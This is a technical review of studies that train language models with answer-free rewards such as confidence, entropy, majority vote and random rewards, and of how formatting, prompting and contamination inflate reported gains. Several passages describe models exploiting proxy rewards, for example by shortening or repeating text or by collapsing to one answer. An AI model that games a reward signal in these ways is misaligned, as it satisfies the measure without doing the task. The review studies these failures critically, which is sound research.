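In *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025) used negative token entropy as the reward, a method they called RENT. They tested five models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on five benchmarks, and accuracy rose in all 25 combinations. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct improved from 0.780 to 0.900 on GSM8K, from 0.423 to 0.501 on problems from the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC), and from 0.110 to 0.270 on the harder American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). The paper gives two figures for the model's final accuracy on MATH500, 0.791 and 0.823, both above the starting 0.762.

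RENT trained and tested each model on the same questions, without using the answers, on every benchmark except GSM8K. Those gains show that a model can adapt to a particular set of questions, but they are weaker evidence that it will do better on new ones. The AIME set has only 30 questions, so the improvement there is about five more correct answers. On the same model, a majority-vote reward did about as well as RENT on four of the benchmarks and got about three fewer AIME questions right.

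Prabhudesai and colleagues also measured, before training, how well confidence in different parts of a response, calculated from token entropy, correlated with correctness. Confidence in the last part of the response was a much better guide than confidence in the first part, but confidence in the final-answer tokens alone was a poor one. (The paper's introduction describes this differently, as though the final-answer tokens mattered most.) Final-answer tokens are probably a poor guide because the reasoning has usually settled the answer before the model writes it, so the model is nearly certain of those tokens whether the answer is right or wrong. Even the best correlations were weak, at roughly 0.25.

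Unlike Saglam and Kalogerias, they recorded two models' confidence and accuracy throughout optimisation. Both rose together, which they take as support for using confidence as a reward. But two quantities that rise over time will correlate strongly whatever the cause, and a run that stops while both are still rising doesn't show what further optimisation would do.

Li, Skripkin and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Is All You Need*, derived their reward from majority voting. They asked how likely two independent responses are to be identical, which is the sum of the squared probabilities of all possible responses:

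F = Σ p(y)²

In the Australian example, F is 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46. It reaches its maximum of 1 when the model always gives the same response, whether or not that response is correct. F is also the average probability of a sampled response, so training can raise it by using each response's probability as its reward. Li and colleagues call this reinforcement learning via self-confidence (RLSC).

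Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained for only 10 or 20 steps on the 30 AIME questions from 2024, with 16 responses per question. Its accuracy rose from 13.3% to 26.7% on those questions, from 51.4% to 72.6% on MATH500, and from 10.7% to 32.4% on Minerva Math, another set of mathematics problems. The 1.5B version also improved on mathematics, but its accuracy on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, fell from 19.2% to 15.8%.

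Confidence itself probably did not produce these gains. The published algorithm weights each response by its probability plus a small constant, such as 0.1. If a response has 500 tokens, each with a probability of 0.97, its total probability is about 0.0000002, so nearly all of its weight comes from the constant. Training therefore gives confident and unconfident long responses almost the same weight. Li and colleagues also note that the original model often failed to function properly in their tests, which left a lot of room for gains from better formatting.

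### What the sharpening theorem predicts

He and colleagues later tried to explain the gains and their limits. They started from a standard result about rewards with a KL penalty. For a fixed reward r, the best policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by e^(r/β), then rescales the results to sum to one.

With a majority-vote reward, r is 1 for responses that give the majority answer and 0 for all others. If the majority answer has a share p of the probability, its new share is

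p′ = p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

When β = 1, each update multiplies the odds in favour of the majority answer by e, or about 2.718. If the majority share starts at 0.40, the numerator is 0.40 × 2.718 = 1.087 and the denominator is 1.087 + 0.60 = 1.687, so the first update raises the share to 0.64. The second update raises it to 0.83 and the third to 0.93.

According to the theorem, the majority answer's share converges to 1 if this process continues. Once the combined share of the other answers is small, each update multiplies it by about e^(−1/β), or 0.37 for β = 1. The different ways of reaching the majority answer keep their relative probabilities, so in the limit the model always gives that answer but can still vary its reasoning.

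That rate applies only if each update reaches the best possible policy, and real updates move only part of the way there. He and colleagues trained a model on one problem at a time, with 1,024 responses per step. On one problem, the majority share rose from 13% at the first step to 39% at the tenth and 99.8% at the fiftieth. The other three problems followed a similar course.

The formula also replaces the reference model with the current one after every update. If the reference stayed fixed at the original model, the share in the example would stop at 0.64. In practice, β is often too small for a fixed reference to make much difference. With β = 0.005, a value that He and colleagues tested, e^(1/β) is e²⁰⁰, and the best policy puts almost all its probability on the majority answer even with a fixed reference.

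Suppose the majority answer to each of ten questions starts with a share of 0.40 and, where that answer is wrong, the right answer starts with 0.25. The table shows the expected accuracy of a sampled response, with β = 1, for a model whose majority answer is right on six of the questions and for one whose majority answer is right on two.

| Updates | Majority share | Accuracy if six majorities are right | Accuracy if two majorities are right |
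|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.53 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.57 | 0.21 |
| Limit | 1 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

Accuracy approaches the share of questions whose majority answer is right, which is the accuracy the original model would get by sampling many responses and taking a vote. Training therefore lets the model match that vote with a single response, but it cannot do better than the vote on these questions.

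The theorem assumes that the majority answer to each question never changes, and predicts that accuracy will then rise or fall and level off. Accuracy can reach zero only if every majority answer was wrong at the start.

A related measure, *reward accuracy*, is the share of responses that receive the same reward they would have received with an answer key. In the model with six right majorities, it starts at 0.74. Every response to those six questions gets the right reward, and so do the 35% of responses to the other four that give neither the majority answer nor the correct one. As the responses converge, those minority answers disappear and reward accuracy falls to 0.60, even though accuracy is rising. A moderate fall in reward accuracy is therefore compatible with the theorem, but it can fall towards zero only if the majority answers change from right to wrong.

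### What happened in longer training

He et al. compared majority-vote training with ground-truth training, which uses the correct answers. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 mathematics problems, sampling eight responses to each. They tested each trained model on AMC and AIME questions, averaging accuracy over 32 responses per question.

At first, majority-vote training matched or exceeded ground-truth training on all three test sets. Later, reward accuracy and test accuracy fell while the majority-vote reward kept rising. Policy entropy, the model's average uncertainty about its next token, fell faster than it did under ground-truth training.

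They looked for settings that would prevent the decline, using five rewards: majority vote, self-certainty, token entropy, average log-probability and the probability of the whole response. For each reward, they varied four settings one at a time:

- **Sampling temperature**, which controls how random the responses are. Lower temperatures made majority-vote training unstable, and higher ones kept it stable for longer but reduced its best accuracy.
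- **Mini-batch size**, which determines how many updates the software makes before sampling new responses. With the smallest size, majority-vote training collapsed within 20 steps. The model had changed by the time the software applied many of the rewards.
- **The KL penalty**, which delayed the majority-vote decline by only about 40 steps.
- **The number of responses per question**. Majority-vote training with 32 responses collapsed within 180 steps, while with eight or fewer it lasted through the whole dataset.

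More responses make the vote a more reliable measure of which answer the model favours, but they also push the model more strongly towards that answer. He et al. report that performance eventually declined under nearly all settings, and that even the most stable ones collapsed after roughly 1,000 steps. RLSC training stopped after at most 20 steps, and a version of Intuitor trained on programming problems stopped after 50. Their early successes could therefore have been measured while performance was still rising, before a similar decline.

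He et al. call this rise and fall universal, which goes somewhat beyond their results. Self-certainty stayed stable with every number of responses they tried, and mini-batch size hardly affected it, but it improved accuracy very little in those runs. A reward that changes the model slowly may only postpone the decline, but the runs that did not collapse cannot confirm this.

### Different rewards fail in different ways

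Accuracy declined gradually when the reward was majority vote or self-certainty. The other three rewards also changed the form of the responses, in ways that follow from their formulas.

Rewarding models for the probability they assign to their whole response made the responses too short. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a response of 10 tokens has a total probability of 0.35 and one of 100 tokens has 0.00003. The model can therefore increase its reward far more by leaving out its reasoning than by improving it.

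Token entropy and average log-probability had the opposite effect, because both are averages over the response. Suppose a response has 100 tokens with an average entropy of 0.5. Adding 400 tokens of repeated text with an entropy of 0.01 lowers the average to about 0.11. The model can earn a higher reward by repeating itself, since repeated text is easy to predict.

He and colleagues suggest averaging the log-probability over the tokens to remove the preference for short responses. That would probably work, but the result is the average log-probability reward, which encouraged repetition. Majority vote avoids both problems because it uses only the final answer.

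### Amplification on single problems

The 25 single-problem runs described earlier help explain when training corrects a mistake. In each run, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on one problem for 100 rounds, with eight responses per round and average log-probability as the reward. Only three runs changed whether the model's top answer was right.

The outcome depended mainly on whether the highest-reward response was usually correct. On the two problems that went from wrong to right, the model's top answer was wrong at first, but its highest-reward response was usually correct. The two can differ because the top answer was generated by taking the most likely token at each step, which does not always produce the response with the highest average log-probability. On the problem that went from right to wrong, the highest-reward response alternated between correct and incorrect.

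In a further test, He and colleagues chose six problems on which the highest-reward response was mostly wrong, and trained the model separately on each. This strengthened its mistakes on those problems, yet its answers to two other problems changed from wrong to right. Training on one problem can therefore change the answer to another, which the theorem leaves out. The result does not show that training on wrong answers helps in general, because the researchers already knew that sharpening could correct the answers to the two test problems. Both had gone from wrong to right when the model trained on them directly.

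### Why the majority answer changes

He et al. argue that majority answers stay stable because their share of the probability only rises. This argument is reasonable when a model trains on a single problem, and in their four tests with 1,024 responses per step, the majority never changed. But when a model trains on thousands of problems, each update on one problem also affects its answers to all the others.

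In one of their experiments, they fixed the rewards for 1,024 problems using the model's initial majority answers, then made 1,024 updates without sampling again. Agreement reached 100%, but accuracy on all three test sets fell to zero. Wrong training labels alone would not explain zero accuracy on questions the model had not trained on.

*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) provides direct evidence that the majority answer can change. During majority-vote training, Qwen3-1.7B-Base came to answer "1" to nearly every question. The training reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996, while accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%. The correct answer was 1 for about 2.4% of the questions, so the model was right only on those.

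Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, explains this with a simplified model in which every question has two possible answers, A and B. Each question has its own parameter, and a shared parameter moves every answer in the same direction. In a language model, the shared parameter could represent a general preference for short answers or for a particular number.

If the vote uses three responses and p is the probability of A, the average push towards A from one question is

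F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

The push is positive when p is above 0.5 and negative when it is below. With N questions, the log-odds of A on a given question change at a rate proportional to

F/N + λ² × (average F over all questions)

where λ is the strength of the shared parameter.

Suppose there are 1,000 questions and λ is 0.2. A has a probability of 0.6 on 600 of them, and B does on the other 400. F is 0.048 for a question that favours A and −0.048 for one that favours B, so the average is 0.0096. The own push of a question that favours B is −0.048/1,000, or −0.000048. The shared push towards A is 0.04 × 0.0096, or 0.00038, which is eight times stronger. If it continues, the question's majority answer changes from B to A, and the question then adds to the push towards A. A question's own push is stronger when there are fewer questions, which helps explain why small datasets are safer.

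Ding tested the idea by training a small Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to judge whether the first three of six digits add up to more than the last three. The network trained briefly on correct answers, then on its own majority vote. In the runs that collapsed, it gave the same answer to every input and its accuracy fell to chance. Ding then changed the network so that any uniform shift towards one answer cancelled out, and no run collapsed. When Ding added a uniform shift back, the network collapsed again.

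This is strong evidence for the mechanism in a small network with two possible answers, but in large language models, questions can affect one another in many more ways. Even in the small network, rewarding an equal balance between the two answers did not preserve accuracy. The network stopped giving the same answer to every question, but its answers followed another pattern unrelated to the task.

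Majority answers can also be wrong from the start. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the share of questions with a wrong majority answer rises sharply with difficulty. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct trained on AIME questions from 2025, where nearly all its majority answers were wrong. Its responses came to agree almost completely, and its accuracy fell to zero. The sharpening theorem can explain this result even if the majority answers never changed.

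### Removing the wrong majority answers

If wrong majority answers cause the collapse, removing them should prevent it. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, using Qwen3 base models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. They compared training on correct answers, on majority answers, and on majority answers with the wrong ones masked so that those questions did not affect the update.

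With unmasked majority answers, performance improved at first and then fell quickly. The accuracy of the majority answers was already declining before the sharp drop, so the answers were changing during training. With the wrong answers masked, performance remained stable. The same pattern appeared with another model, Phi4-mini-instruct, and on logic puzzles.

Masking needs an answer key to identify the wrong majorities, so it can be used to diagnose the problem but not to train without answers. The masked runs still rewarded agreement, but only when the agreed answer was correct, which suggests that greater confidence is not harmful in itself.

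Wang and colleagues also compared the best scores from each kind of training on DAPO-17k, averaged over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | Majority answers | Correct answers | Share of the gain from correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 14.9% | 23.2% | 26.7% | 70% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 14.7% | 32.0% | 41.1% | 66% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 25.4% | 36.5% | 44.6% | 58% |

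Even at its best, majority-vote training achieved only about three fifths to two thirds of the gain available from correct answers, and the shortfall was greatest for the largest model.

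## How much of the early gain is better formatting?

Confidence rewards often raise a model's score within the first 20 or so training steps. Some of this gain comes from answers that were already correct but the grader could not read. In one experiment that counted such answers, they accounted for the whole gain. In another experiment, rewarding format alone produced about half the gain of a confidence method on one mathematics test, but no gain with a different model. Several reported gains also shrink or disappear when the untrained model gets a better prompt.

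### Why formatting affects the score

Researchers usually mark mathematics benchmarks with software. The prompt asks the model to put its final answer in a box, using the LaTeX command \boxed{}, and the software compares the contents of the box with the correct answer. If the question is 12 × 13, a response that ends "so the answer is 156" without a box scores zero, just like one that gives the wrong answer, 165. A response also scores zero if it reaches the length limit before the box.

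This matters most for base models, which have been trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. They often leave out the box. As with label mass, a model can learn the form of an answer without learning which answer is right.

### Counting answers in any format

*No Free Lunch* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained the base model Qwen2.5-3B on its own confidence and sorted its MATH500 responses by both correctness and format.

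| Training steps | Correct, right format | Correct, wrong format | Wrong, right format | Wrong, wrong format | Correct in any format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 31 | 169 | 36 | 291 |
| 20 | 288 | 1 | 204 | 2 | 289 |
| 40 | 261 | 0 | 233 | 2 | 261 |

The last figure is the sum of the counts for step 40. The June 2025 paper instead gives 235 correct and 261 wrong, apparently swapping the two totals, and repeats the 235 in its text. Each row also adds up to 495 or 496 rather than the benchmark's 500 questions, so the fall from 291 to 289 is best read as no change.

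If a grader counted only boxed answers, the score would rise from 260 to 288 in the first 20 steps. Thirty fewer correct answers were lost to bad formatting, while the total number of correct answers, in any format, fell by two. Over the next 20 steps, the boxed score fell to 261. The model was then giving 30 fewer correct answers in total than at the start, but the boxed score was still one higher because fewer correct answers were lost to bad formatting.

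The count of correct answers in the wrong format could be too high, since a grader that accepts any format may count a number in the working as the final answer. If a third of the 31 were counted in error, the starting total would be about 281 and the real gain after 20 steps would be about eight answers. Formatting would still explain most of the increase.

A confidence reward never checks for a box, but Zhang and colleagues suggest that it improves formatting by making responses shorter, so more of them reach the box before the length limit. They think it shortens responses by discouraging words such as "but" and "wait", which often introduce a second look at the reasoning. They also think that this eventually makes the model stick to its first idea even when it is wrong. In a run that rewarded self-certainty, the frequency of these words in Qwen2.5-3B's responses fell from 0.007 to 0.004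 after 20 steps and 0.003 after 40. Most of the drop came while the number of correct answers was steady, so it is a weak explanation for the later loss of correct answers.

### Were the untrained models tested fairly?

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning in 2025, three of which used confidence rewards. Most of the papers reported much lower scores for the untrained model than those from Qwen's developers or a standardised evaluation. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored lower than the untrained model had in these other tests.

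Baobao Algorithm Notes, in *Do Recent LLM‑RL Papers Overstate Their Gains?*, summarises the problems they found:

- **RENT**, which rewards low entropy, started from a low score on GSM8K because the untrained model did not follow the required output format. With boxed answers, the untrained model scored higher than the trained one.
- **Intuitor**, which rewards self-certainty, tested the untrained model without worked examples in the prompt. With examples, the untrained model matched or beat the trained one.
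- **A third paper**, on minimising entropy, used a sampling temperature of 0.1, which lowered the starting score.

However, Chandak and colleagues took the scores for these comparisons from different sources and did not rerun the models. They acknowledge that comparing a prompt with examples to one without is not entirely fair, and a better prompt might have raised the trained models' scores too. Their review gives good reason to distrust the size of the reported gains, but it does not show that the real gains were zero.

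The choice of prompt can make a large difference to accuracy. Qwen's chat template surrounds each question with text that marks who is speaking. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, found that using this template lowered the MATH500 accuracy of two Qwen2.5 base models by about 20 to 28 percentage points. Base models have not been trained on such templates, so training that uses one can produce a large gain just by adapting the model to the template.

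### Rewards that ignore the answer

A reward that contains no information about correctness should not be able to teach a model mathematics. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Spurious Rewards* with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model with extra mathematical training. Their format reward gave 1 to any response with a non-empty box, even if the answer inside was wrong. Their random reward was 1 or 0 with equal probability, regardless of the response.

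The table compares the trained models with the same model before training, given different prompts. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports the result for irrelevant text, and Wu, Zhang and colleagues report the result without a chat template.

| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Accuracy on MATH500 |
|---|---|
| Untrained, official prompt | 49.4% |
| Untrained, made to begin by saying it will use Python | 64.4% |
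| Untrained, irrelevant text added to the prompt | about 69% |
| Untrained, no chat template | about 72% |
| Trained with the format reward | 63.2% |
| Trained with the random reward | 70.8% |
| Trained on majority answers | 76.5% |
| Trained on correct answers | 78.5% |

Training with random rewards raised accuracy 21.4 percentage points above the untrained model's score with the official prompt, nearly three quarters of the gain from rewarding correct answers. But the untrained model did about as well without the chat template. Training on majority answers, which the model had chosen before training, still scored about four points higher than the untrained model with the best of these prompts.

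The reported gains differ between versions. The latest version of the paper, from February 2026, keeps the gains of 21.4 points for random rewards and 29.1 for correct answers. The format gain of 13.8 points comes from the June 2025 version. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* gives earlier figures of 19.8 points for format and 15.8 for random rewards. The format result also depends heavily on when training stops, since accuracy was 71.4% after 150 steps but 63.2% after 300.

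Even the gain from the format reward did not come entirely from better formatting. Before training, 65% of the model's responses contained Python code, which the model wrote as part of its reasoning but could not run. These responses were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. (One table in the paper gives 35.0% for the others, but only 28.0% fits the overall accuracy of 49.4%.) After 150 steps with the format reward, 93% of responses contained code. On the 152 questions where the model switched from ordinary language to code, its correct answers rose from about 36 to 119, an increase that makes up three quarters of the total gain.

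Shao and colleagues then gave the format reward only to responses without Python, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B no longer improved. If unboxed answers had been the main problem, this reward should still have helped. A gain from a format reward therefore doesn't isolate the contribution of better formatting.

### How can a random reward help?

Random rewards raise and lower a response's probability equally often, so their effects should cancel out. Shao and colleagues trace the gains to *clipping*, a rule in GRPO that limits how far each update can move the model. Once a token's probability has risen more than a set proportion (usually 20%) above its old value, GRPO ignores rewards that would raise it further but still applies those that would lower it. The reverse happens once the probability has fallen by more than that proportion.

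For a token with an old probability of 0.5, the limits are 0.4 and 0.6, and their effects roughly balance. Wu, Zhang and colleagues point out that for a token with an old probability of 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach. Only the lower limit, 0.68, can have an effect, and it pushes the probability back up. Over many updates, tokens that were already likely become more likely.

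A random reward can therefore make a model more confident even though the reward doesn't measure confidence. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this strengthened an existing tendency to write code, which happened to correlate with correct answers. When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, accuracy no longer rose reliably and fell in some runs. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found the same bias in a simpler problem with two equally good choices, where GRPO came to favour whichever was more likely at the start.

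Greater confidence alone may not improve a model. Chen et al. (2026), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, agree that clipping under random rewards lowers policy entropy, but report that minimising entropy is not enough on its own to produce improvement.

### Did the model already know the test questions?

Another possible explanation for the gains is *contamination*, meaning that the test questions were in the model's original training data. Wu, Zhang and colleagues gave models the first 60% of each MATH500 problem and had them continue the text. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the problem exactly in 54.6% of cases and gave the correct answer in 53.6%. For Llama 3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a set of newer problems, Qwen's figures fell to 0% and 2%.

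The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on randomly generated arithmetic problems that it could not have seen. Rewarding correct answers produced steady gains, and the trained model eventually beat the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards produced at most small, unstable gains, which they attribute to learning the format. Those gains faded as the problems became longer.

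Contamination and formatting can also work together, which makes them easy to confuse. If a model has memorised an answer but rarely puts it in a box, learning the format is enough to reveal it. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for memorised answers inside models, and treats a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. A question would also meet that test if the model's original answer was correct and only lacked a box.

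### Does the task suit the model?

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mirage or Method?* that weak rewards can work without contamination. They think these rewards work when the model is already good at the task. They measure this by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k responses is correct. For example, if two of eight sampled responses are correct, pass@1 is 0.25 and pass@4 is 0.79. A model with a low pass@1 and a high pass@k can often find the right answer but does not give it consistently.

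They compared several rewards in the same set-up. Operation is a category of questions in the reasoning benchmark KOR-Bench, and SynLogic is a set of logic puzzles. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Training method | Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | Qwen2.5-7B, Operation | Qwen2.5-7B, SynLogic | Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.8 | 27.2 | 1.5 | 32.5 |
| Format reward | 55.3 | 37.2 | 1.5 | 31.5 |
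| Random reward | 57.5 | 53.6 | 10.2 | 26.8 |
| Majority vote | 69.4 | 56.4 | 2.8 | 37.7 |
| Entropy minimisation | 70.8 | 67.2 | 1.5 | 38.3 |
| Correct answers | 71.0 | 82.4 | 42.6 | 38.6 |

Neither Qwen nor Llama could complete any of the Operation questions exactly from partial text, which suggests that they had not memorised the questions. Both had a high pass@k on these questions, and random rewards improved Qwen by 26.4 points and Llama by 8.8. On SynLogic, where pass@k was low, only rewards based on correct answers produced a large gain.

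This is good evidence against contamination as the only explanation, but it doesn't rule it out for MATH500. Random rewards failed on generated arithmetic, which is compatible with both accounts because those problems were new and the longer ones were also hard for the model. Memorisation may be one of several ways an answer becomes likely enough for a weak reward to bring it out.

A high pass@k can also reflect a formatting problem. If a model knows an answer but boxes it in only one response out of four, a strict grader gives it a pass@1 of 0.25 and a much higher pass@k. So even when the model and task are well matched, a gain may still come from formatting.

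### A perfect format with wrong answers

Formatting can also improve while accuracy falls sharply. In a small 2026 experiment, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct was trained on 100 GSM8K problems with a reward for putting its final answer inside a particular pair of tags. The share of responses in the right format rose from 0.438 to 1.000, while accuracy fell from 0.228 to 0.025. Accuracy was already down to 0.060 after 20 steps.

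The format-only reward never depended on what was inside the tags, so it did not discourage wrong answers. When the reward combined accuracy and format, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, accuracy rose from 0.258 to 0.325 and the format score from 0.390 to 0.838. Each result comes from a single run of a very small model, so the exact figures mean little. But the drop in accuracy under the format-only reward is large enough to show that a model can get better at formatting while getting worse at solving problems, even if it could solve some of them beforehand.

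### What remains after formatting?

A model that reliably follows the output format is more useful even if it knows no more mathematics, because a program that reads answers from a fixed place can't use a correct answer that appears elsewhere. But a clearer prompt or a few examples can often produce the same improvement in formatting without training, so this gain is a poor argument for a new training method.

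Some gains also seem too large for better formatting alone to explain. In the comparison by Wu, Wang and colleagues, entropy minimisation raised Qwen's MATH500 score by 30.0 points, while the format reward raised it by 14.5. On Operation, the gains were 40.0 and 10.0 points. With Llama on MATH500, entropy minimisation raised the score by 5.8 points and the format reward lowered it by 1.0. Differences in how the two methods affect formatting are unlikely to explain all of these gaps.

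The baseline weakens the first of these results. Wu, Zhang and colleagues measured about 68% on MATH500 for untrained Qwen2.5-7B without a chat template, so the 70.8% after entropy minimisation may be only about three points better than a well-prompted model. This comparison is rough, because the two teams' tests may differ in other ways. Llama's gain is harder to attribute to prompting, because the template made much less difference to Llama's score.

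In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) retested several trained models with matched prompts, numbers of attempts and dataset versions. Several widely cited gains shrank substantially or disappeared, but the researchers conclude that training with checkable answers remains effective. This supports reinforcement learning in general more than confidence rewards in particular. Shao and colleagues found that rewarding correct answers had a clear advantage on AIME questions from 2025, which were written after the models' training data ended. Their other rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

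### A control for formatting

The most direct control is to mark every response twice, once for whether the answer is correct in any format and once for whether it follows the required format. Researchers can then split a change in the boxed score into two parts:

change in boxed score = change in correct answers in any format − change in correct answers in the wrong format

The first part is the accuracy gain, and the second is the effect of formatting. For the first 20 steps with Qwen2.5-3B, this gives −2 − (−30) = 28.

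The result depends on how the software finds answers that the model did not put in a box. The small GSM8K experiment compared three methods on the same 500 responses, using another language model to identify each response's final answer. By that standard, 140 responses were correct.

| Method | Correct answers found | Wrong answers counted as correct | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer inside the required tags | 44 | 2 | 9.2% |
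| Correct number anywhere in the response | 135 | 57 | 38.4% |
| Last number in the response | 128 | 5 | 26.6% |

The true figure was 28.0%, so taking the last number came closest. Accepting the correct number anywhere in the response overestimated accuracy because that number often appeared in the working of a wrong answer. Before using any of these methods to judge training, researchers should check a sample of responses from before and after training by hand, since a change in writing style can change how often a method fails.

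For a fair comparison, researchers should also choose the untrained model's prompt on separate questions, trying it with and without a chat template and with a few worked examples. They should give the trained model the same choice of prompts and run both models with the same length limit and sampling settings. They should credit a confidence reward only with accuracy above what the untrained model reaches with its best prompt.

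Two further training runs would help, one with a format-only reward and one with a random reward. The lay summary of *Spurious Rewards* for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning recommends such controls, along with tests on several families of models. The random reward is especially useful because it can increase confidence through clipping alone. If it raises accuracy as much as a confidence reward does when answers are accepted in any format, measuring the model's confidence has added nothing.

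## What can be learned when the baseline is already saturated?

A *saturated baseline* is a starting model whose accuracy or confidence is already so high that it has little room to increase. A model can be saturated in one but not the other. Qwen answered every Order Check question correctly before optimisation, yet its confidence proxy still rose. Zhang and colleagues started with an instruction-tuned model that was already confident but got more than a third of its MATH500 questions wrong. Training it with a confidence reward only made it less accurate.

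### Accuracy at the ceiling

A model can become more confident in answers that are already right without changing its score, so confidence can keep rising after accuracy has reached its limit. Even below that limit, gains are smaller when the starting accuracy is high. For example, a method that corrects a fifth of all errors raises accuracy from 0.50 to 0.60, but only from 0.98 to 0.984.

In Saglam and Kalogerias's experiment, three model-task combinations started at 0.97 or above, and none improved. Across all 12 tasks, optimisation reduced Llama's errors by about 18%. The last column of the table shows how often a method with that chance of correcting each error would still produce no gain.

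| Model and task | Errors at the start, out of 100 | Average search steps | Chance of no gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, Order Check | 0 | 50 | 100% |
| Llama, Order Check | 2 | 44 | 67% |
| Llama, Format Cloning | 3 | 42 | 55% |

Even if the method works, the most likely result in every row is no gain. Qwen's zero gain is therefore not evidence for or against the proxy, and Llama's two results of zero gain are barely informative.

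Qwen's result is some evidence that optimisation rarely spoils correct answers. If optimisation spoiled 3% of them, the chance of all 100 staying correct would be about 5%.

The ceiling depends on the model as well as the task. Gemma started at 0.78 on Order Check, and the four methods that Saglam and Kalogerias compared scored between 0.70 and 0.87. Harder questions of the same kind might separate the methods on Qwen too. Researchers could also record the probability the model assigns to the right answer on each new question, which can still rise when accuracy cannot.

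### Accuracy near the floor

Gemma's accuracy started at 0.03 on both Relation Analysis and Count & Navigation. Optimisation raised it to 0.12 on Relation Analysis but did not change it on Count & Navigation.

The gain on Relation Analysis is probably real. Gemma had only three right answers before optimisation, so at worst, optimisation corrected 12 answers and spoiled three. McNemar's test would give a p-value of about 0.02 in that case, and a smaller one if fewer answers were spoiled. But this is one of 36 combinations of model and task, so a result like it could still occur by chance.

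Gemma's zero gain on Count & Navigation is more informative than a zero gain on a saturated baseline, because there was plenty of room to improve. If optimisation had corrected the same share of errors there as on Relation Analysis, Gemma would have gained about 11 correct answers.

Exact-match scoring can hide progress when accuracy is near zero. Suppose each answer is a list of five names, and the model gets each name right half the time, independently of the others. The whole list is then right 3% of the time. If the model improves to 65% on each name, the whole list is right 12% of the time. With ten names, the same improvement raises accuracy only from 0.1% to 1.3%, which could easily look like no change in a test of 120 questions. Scoring each part of the answer separately would reveal the improvement.

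Gemma's zero on Format Check has a simpler cause, since the starting gate skipped every question. Gemma averaged only nine steps on Dictionary Search, compared with 22 to 71 on the ten remaining tasks, so the gate may have skipped many questions there too. Publishing the number of skipped questions for each task would show which zeros came from searches that never started.

### Can latent capability be identified in advance?

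Saglam and Kalogerias attribute Gemma's results to latent capability, but they infer that capability from the improvement it is meant to explain. Testing the explanation requires measuring capability before optimisation. One candidate measure is pass@k, which Wu, Wang and colleagues used to assess how well a task suits a model. If Gemma's pass@k were much higher on Relation Analysis than on Count & Navigation, that would be independent evidence for the explanation. Pass@k doesn't work for True-or-False tasks, because a model that guesses at random has a pass@8 of 99.6%.

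Accuracy with a different prompt or method is another possible predictor of gains, but it would have wrongly predicted one for Gemma on Format Check, where DEmO did well and the embedding search never began.

He et al. propose an indicator of how much a model will gain from reinforcement learning with correct answers. They train the model on its own majority votes and record the step at which reward accuracy falls below 1%, called the *Model Collapse Step*. Across seven models, those that took longer to collapse gained more from training on correct answers. The indicator predicted these gains better than the difference between pass@256 and pass@1. Computing it took 1.19 billion tokens, compared with 6.66 billion for the full training runs.

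Measuring reward accuracy requires an answer key, so the description of the indicator as needing no correct answers is true only of the training. Three of the seven models collapse after 14 to 22 steps and the other four after 112 to 195, so the correlation could mostly reflect a difference between these two groups.

### How large is a 300% gain?

Saglam and Kalogerias report that Gemma improved by 300% on Relation Analysis, from 3 to 12 correct answers out of 100.

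Three measures of such a gain are common. If accuracy rises from a to b, the absolute gain is b − a, the relative gain is (b − a)/a, and the share of errors removed is (b − a)/(1 − a). The table shows all three measures for three results with the same absolute gain.

| Model and task | Accuracy | Absolute gain | Relative gain | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, Relation Analysis | 0.03 → 0.12 | 0.09 | 300% | 9% |
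| Llama, Relation Analysis | 0.47 → 0.56 | 0.09 | 19% | 17% |
| Llama, Order Adjustment | 0.86 → 0.95 | 0.09 | about 11% | 64% |

Gemma's result looks by far the best by relative gain and the worst by share of errors removed. Relative gain is unstable when baseline accuracy is near zero, because one extra correct answer can double the score. The share of errors removed is unstable when baseline accuracy is near 100%, and for Qwen on Order Check it is zero divided by zero because the baseline made no errors.

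The choice of measure can also affect the correlation between confidence gains and accuracy gains. Llama's result on Format Check ranks first among the 12 tasks by relative gain but sixth by share of errors removed. Saglam and Kalogerias used absolute gains for their correlation test, a sensible default because they count every additional correct answer equally.

### When the model is already confident

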